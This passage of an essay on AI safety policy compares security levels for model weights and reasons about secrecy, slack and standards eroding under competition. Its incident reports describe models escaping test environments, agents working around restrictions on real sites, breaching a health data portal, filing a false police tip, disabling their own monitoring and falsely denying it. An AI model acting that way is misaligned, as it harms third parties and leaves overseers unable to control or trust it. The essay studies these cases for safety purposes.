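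Other developers had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions escapes from test environments at Anthropic and Meta. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Seventeen of the 19 were by Anthropic models, mostly Mythos 5.

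The formula for added harm doesn't apply to escapes. A thief who steals an AI gets something others may soon have anyway, but an escaped AI that breaks into a hospital does the same damage whether or not a rival has built a similar one. A project therefore has as much reason to contain its AI as it would if it were the only project.

### RAND's five levels

Yudkowsky's scale for opsec jumps from keeping out a little brother to keeping out major governments. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND, offers a finer scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop. The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same title by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

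| Level | Attackers it should stop | Nearest of Yudkowsky's levels |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Improving |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | (none) |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | (none) |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Adequate |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Excellent |

The SL levels only roughly match Yudkowsky's. SL4 is close to his "adequate", while SL5 must also withstand a special effort by a government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write requirements for SL5, describes attackers with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

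Even SL5 doesn't make theft impossible. One participant in an online discussion took it to mean that a top-priority Chinese operation to steal the weights would have an 80–90% chance of failing within two years. If the risk is spread evenly over the two years, the chance of theft in one year is about 5–11%. That would be a terrible risk for the project in the 2017 plan. With many projects, using the 2% and six months from above, it adds no more than about 0.1 percentage points. Another participant doubted that state-proof security exists at all, and complained that documents defining security levels tend to confuse security with enforcing a policy. A project can enforce its policy perfectly and still lose its weights through something the policy didn't cover.

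Outsiders can't easily find out which of RAND's security levels the leading developers meet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, noted that this wasn't publicly stated anywhere and could only offer a personal estimate. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. Some of its work had evidently been below the standard it now thought necessary. But OpenAI didn't say which RAND level that standard corresponds to, so outsiders can't compare it with what other companies do.

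SL3 looks like a sensible minimum for projects in this situation, because criminals and disloyal employees would gain the most time from a theft. SL4 and SL5 are still worth having where governments can help pay for them. A project would need SL5 only if it planned something that made it a top-priority target, or had an AI far more dangerous than anything its rivals could build.

### What to keep private

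With many projects, the reasons for secrecy differ between model weights, methods for making AI more capable, and findings about safety.

A developer should keep the weights of its most capable models private, because once it publishes weights, it can't take them back, watch how people use them or stop people from removing the safeguards. It could still reasonably publish the weights of a model it knew to be fairly harmless.

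Methods are much harder to keep secret than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that weights are a single digital object, whereas methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can reveal a method in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. The report lists 44 kinds of attack and proposes five further levels for protecting methods. RAND uses these levels to describe protection and doesn't say which one a company should have.

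When several developers are nearly level, rivals have already made many of a company's discoveries or soon will. Keeping the rest private still slows the field a little and keeps less careful groups further behind. These benefits no longer justify very damaging restrictions, such as forbidding researchers to tell colleagues enough for them to notice mistakes.

Safety findings are different, because if any project can cause a catastrophe, each one benefits when the others become safer. Suppose five projects each carry an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 22.6%, and one of them discovers a method that cuts a project's risk to 2%. The total falls only to 20.2% if it keeps the method to itself, but to 9.6% if it shares the method and all five use it. Even a project that cares only about its own survival therefore benefits from sharing.

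Some findings belong to more than one group. Training AI from human feedback began partly as alignment research, and it also made chatbots much more useful and profitable. A detailed account of how a model escaped from a test environment helps other developers check their own environments, but it also shows attackers where to look. Software companies often fix a flaw before they describe it, and AI developers could do the same. A company could also hide an embarrassing safety failure by calling it a capability secret, so outsiders would sometimes need to see the evidence before agreeing that it should stay private.

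### Slack instead of a lead

If nobody is going to stop a project's rivals, the project needs slack rather than a lead long enough for a pivotal act. Slack is time and money it can give up without collapsing or feeling forced to release something dangerous. A lead provides slack, but so do cash reserves, patient investors and customers who don't leave as soon as a competitor has a better model.

OpenAI used some of its slack in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. Earlier, it had stopped much of its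 model development for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, as Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

OpenAI didn't have a two-year lead, and apparently had no clear lead at all. Yet by mid-November it had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model on Epoch's index. So a company can shelve a model and remain competitive, at least when the delay is short. This is only one case, and shelving the model may have been easier than usual because other industry leaders were also calling for a slowdown. OpenAI itself says in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) that pausing hurt it competitively.

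Everyday safety measures use up slack as well. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If computing power were the only thing limiting OpenAI's progress, work that used to take ten months would take twelve. A company with two months to spare could absorb that, but one that expected to lose its customers after a one-month delay would be tempted to reduce the monitoring.

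Slack of a few months is enough only for problems that people can fix in a few months. Suppose a developer finds a serious fault, and the repair has a 50% chance of taking one month, a 40% chance of taking six and a 10% chance of taking two years. With two months of slack, the developer can wait for the repair in half the cases, and with six months, in nine out of ten. If the repair takes longer than the slack allows, the developer has to abandon the model or use it with the fault. Yudkowsky thinks alignment will almost certainly take too long to fix within a few months, so he wouldn't accept slack as a substitute for a lead, though without exclusion even a long lead would only postpone the disaster.

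### Models that nobody has released

Delaying a release protects customers and the people they might harm, but the company still has the model, and its staff may be using it. According to Anthropic's risk report, the company's most capable model on 15 July 2026 was one it used only internally. An AI that wanted to escape or gain power could try before release, so a project needs trustworthy command and the alignment mindset long before it has a product.

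OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had concluded that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI calls this level of ability "critical" and requires stronger safeguards while developing such a model, as well as before releasing it.

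The incidents of 2026 show that a system can cause harm before anyone decides to sell it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

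In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI later described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

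None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe, but a much more capable AI could follow the same path from an internal test or an ordinary instruction into systems that nobody meant it to touch. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and was relying on isolation to contain them. Someone with the security mindset would have asked what would happen if the isolation failed while the safeguards were reduced, and perhaps someone did, but the break-in still happened.

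Command serves a somewhat different purpose than in the 2017 plan, because deleting the work achieves less when four other companies have similar models. A project still needs someone who can halt a training run or take a model away from the staff who depend on it, and executives must not be able to overrule that person just because a competitor is about to release something. Agents that can switch off their own monitoring also weaken command, because the people in charge may not know there is anything to stop.

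Outsiders have begun to check whether companies have their own AI agents under control. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluation group METR studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without their developer's knowledge or permission.

In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

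This is worrying because every developer is trying to increase capability. If the risk is low mainly because models are weak, it will rise as they improve unless alignment and safeguards improve at least as quickly. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on the published report would have been too optimistic, which is another reason to share safety findings, at least with independent reviewers.

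One careful project does little to reduce the total risk when many others are careless. If five projects each carried an independent 50% risk, humanity would have about a 3% chance of surviving all of them. Making one of them perfectly safe would raise that chance only to about 6%. In the 2017 plan, only one project needs the alignment mindset, because that project stops the others. Without a pivotal act or exclusion, every project able to build a fatal AGI has to meet the same standard.

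### What high-reliability engineering asks for

Byrnes has described what the alignment mindset might involve in practice. From 2015 to 2021 he worked as a physicist at an engineering firm. He wasn't a reliability engineer, but some of his colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor for use inside the sun's outer atmosphere. The sensor had to work the first time because nobody could test it there beforehand.

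In such projects, the engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters. For example, a sensor might have to report a quantity every few milliseconds, within a stated margin of error, over a stated temperature range. They also have to understand the device well enough to explain why it will work in conditions they can't reproduce. Then they run many kinds of safe tests and compare the results with numerical predictions.

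Comparing the measured error with the predicted error is stricter than checking whether the sensor passes. Suppose the sensor is allowed an error of up to five units, and the engineers predict an error of two. If they measure three, the sensor passes, but they have learned that they don't fully understand it. Whatever caused the extra unit of error might cause ten near the sun. A company that checks only whether its AI passed a safety test would miss this kind of warning.

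Byrnes doesn't think anyone can apply these methods directly to AGI. People would want an AGI to found and run a company for years, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have written down what Bezos should do about cloud computing, because the business didn't exist yet. Much of the AGI's value would likewise come from doing things its developers hadn't thought of. Byrnes suspects that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motives instead of its actions, but he doesn't know how to write or test one.

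He distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car might work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and fail completely in cold rain. Likewise, AIs can be reliable at a familiar task and go wrong in unfamiliar situations. He thinks gradual progress doesn't solve this, because at some point AIs will have their first real opportunity to take power permanently, and no safe test can reproduce that.

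One reader thought Byrnes was asking too much at once. The reader suggested that developers could aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time, and that this might be a large part of the solution. Byrnes called that better than nothing. This approach would help with incidents like those of 2026, many of which involved restrictions that developers could test thousands of times.

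OpenAI has set itself a similar goal. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on a leading model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a full, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Byrnes would probably reply that engineers most need to understand what they are building when it brings new complexity. He thinks AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for such work, and mostly the desire, and he refers readers to Yudkowsky's standards.

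### Honesty toward the people at risk

Yudkowsky asks for a commitment to humanity's considered wishes because the 2017 project would have sole control of AGI. If several projects have AGI, no single group of leaders decides the long-term future, so any one group's views on postbiological civilization matter much less. People who would be terrible rulers may therefore be tolerable as leaders of one project among several.

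The ordinary part of the standard is not harming other people in pursuit of a goal, and it matters more when projects are already affecting strangers. The Australian government didn't learn about the breach of its Medicare portal until September, about three months after it happened. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A project that meant well toward humanity would tell the people its AI had harmed as soon as it learned of the harm.

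There is still some reason to want the stricter commitment. Even if projects are close together today, a sudden breakthrough could put one well ahead, and its leaders could then have the kind of power Yudkowsky worried about without having planned a pivotal act. Project leaders would find it easier to accept limits on that power beforehand, when any of them might be the one who falls behind.

### Whether the standards sink together

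A company that bases its standards on its rivals' standards may lower them when its rivals lower theirs. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main set of rules on severe risks, let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm what had happened, announce the change and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

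These conditions are sensible for one company, but they may not be enough if several companies follow the same rule. Suppose one of five developers has weak safeguards and carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, while the other four carry 0.2% each. The total risk is about 1.8%. If the four relax their safeguards until each carries 0.8%, the total rises to about 4.1%, even though each has added only about 0.6 points and is still more careful than the weakest company.

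The calculation of added harm from theft has the same weakness. Suppose three companies have similar models and each faces a 30% chance of theft, so the chance of at least one theft is about 66%. If one company cuts its own chance to 10%, the overall chance falls only to 56%. Assume that the first theft adds one point of risk, as in the earlier example, and that later thefts add none. The company has then reduced the risk by about 0.1 points, half of what it would achieve if it were the only target, and it might decide that this isn't worth the money. If all three companies cut their chance to 10%, the chance of at least one theft falls to 27%, and together they reduce the risk by almost 0.4 points.

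A common legal minimum can stop competition from pushing standards below it, because a company can't excuse itself from the law by pointing to a careless rival. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, including those of the European Union's AI Act, and some of it applies only above computing thresholds set by law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* can go further, but the company can rewrite it whenever it likes. If competition led OpenAI to weaken the *Preparedness Framework*, the legal requirements would still apply.

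OpenAI has asked for more of these common rules. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it urges governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. It has also promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support. In late 2026 it proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't settle where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

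OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options for the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to compute, but two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in hacking ability or persistence, depending on their later training. A company could keep its model short of the perplexity threshold while making it far more dangerous in other ways, so judging the threshold would depend largely on the other tests.

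Companies that help write a legal minimum also have an interest in choosing one they already meet. Some of Yudkowsky's standards are easier to put into law than others. An inspector can check whether a company keeps its weights on isolated machines, reports incidents promptly, and has someone with authority to halt training. It is much harder to check whether that person would recognize a training run that should be stopped.

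The bills before Congress and the international agreement that Britain wants could set parts of such a minimum, but neither was in force by early December 2026. Even under an American law, companies could cite a Chinese rival as a reason to relax any standard the law left to their judgment.
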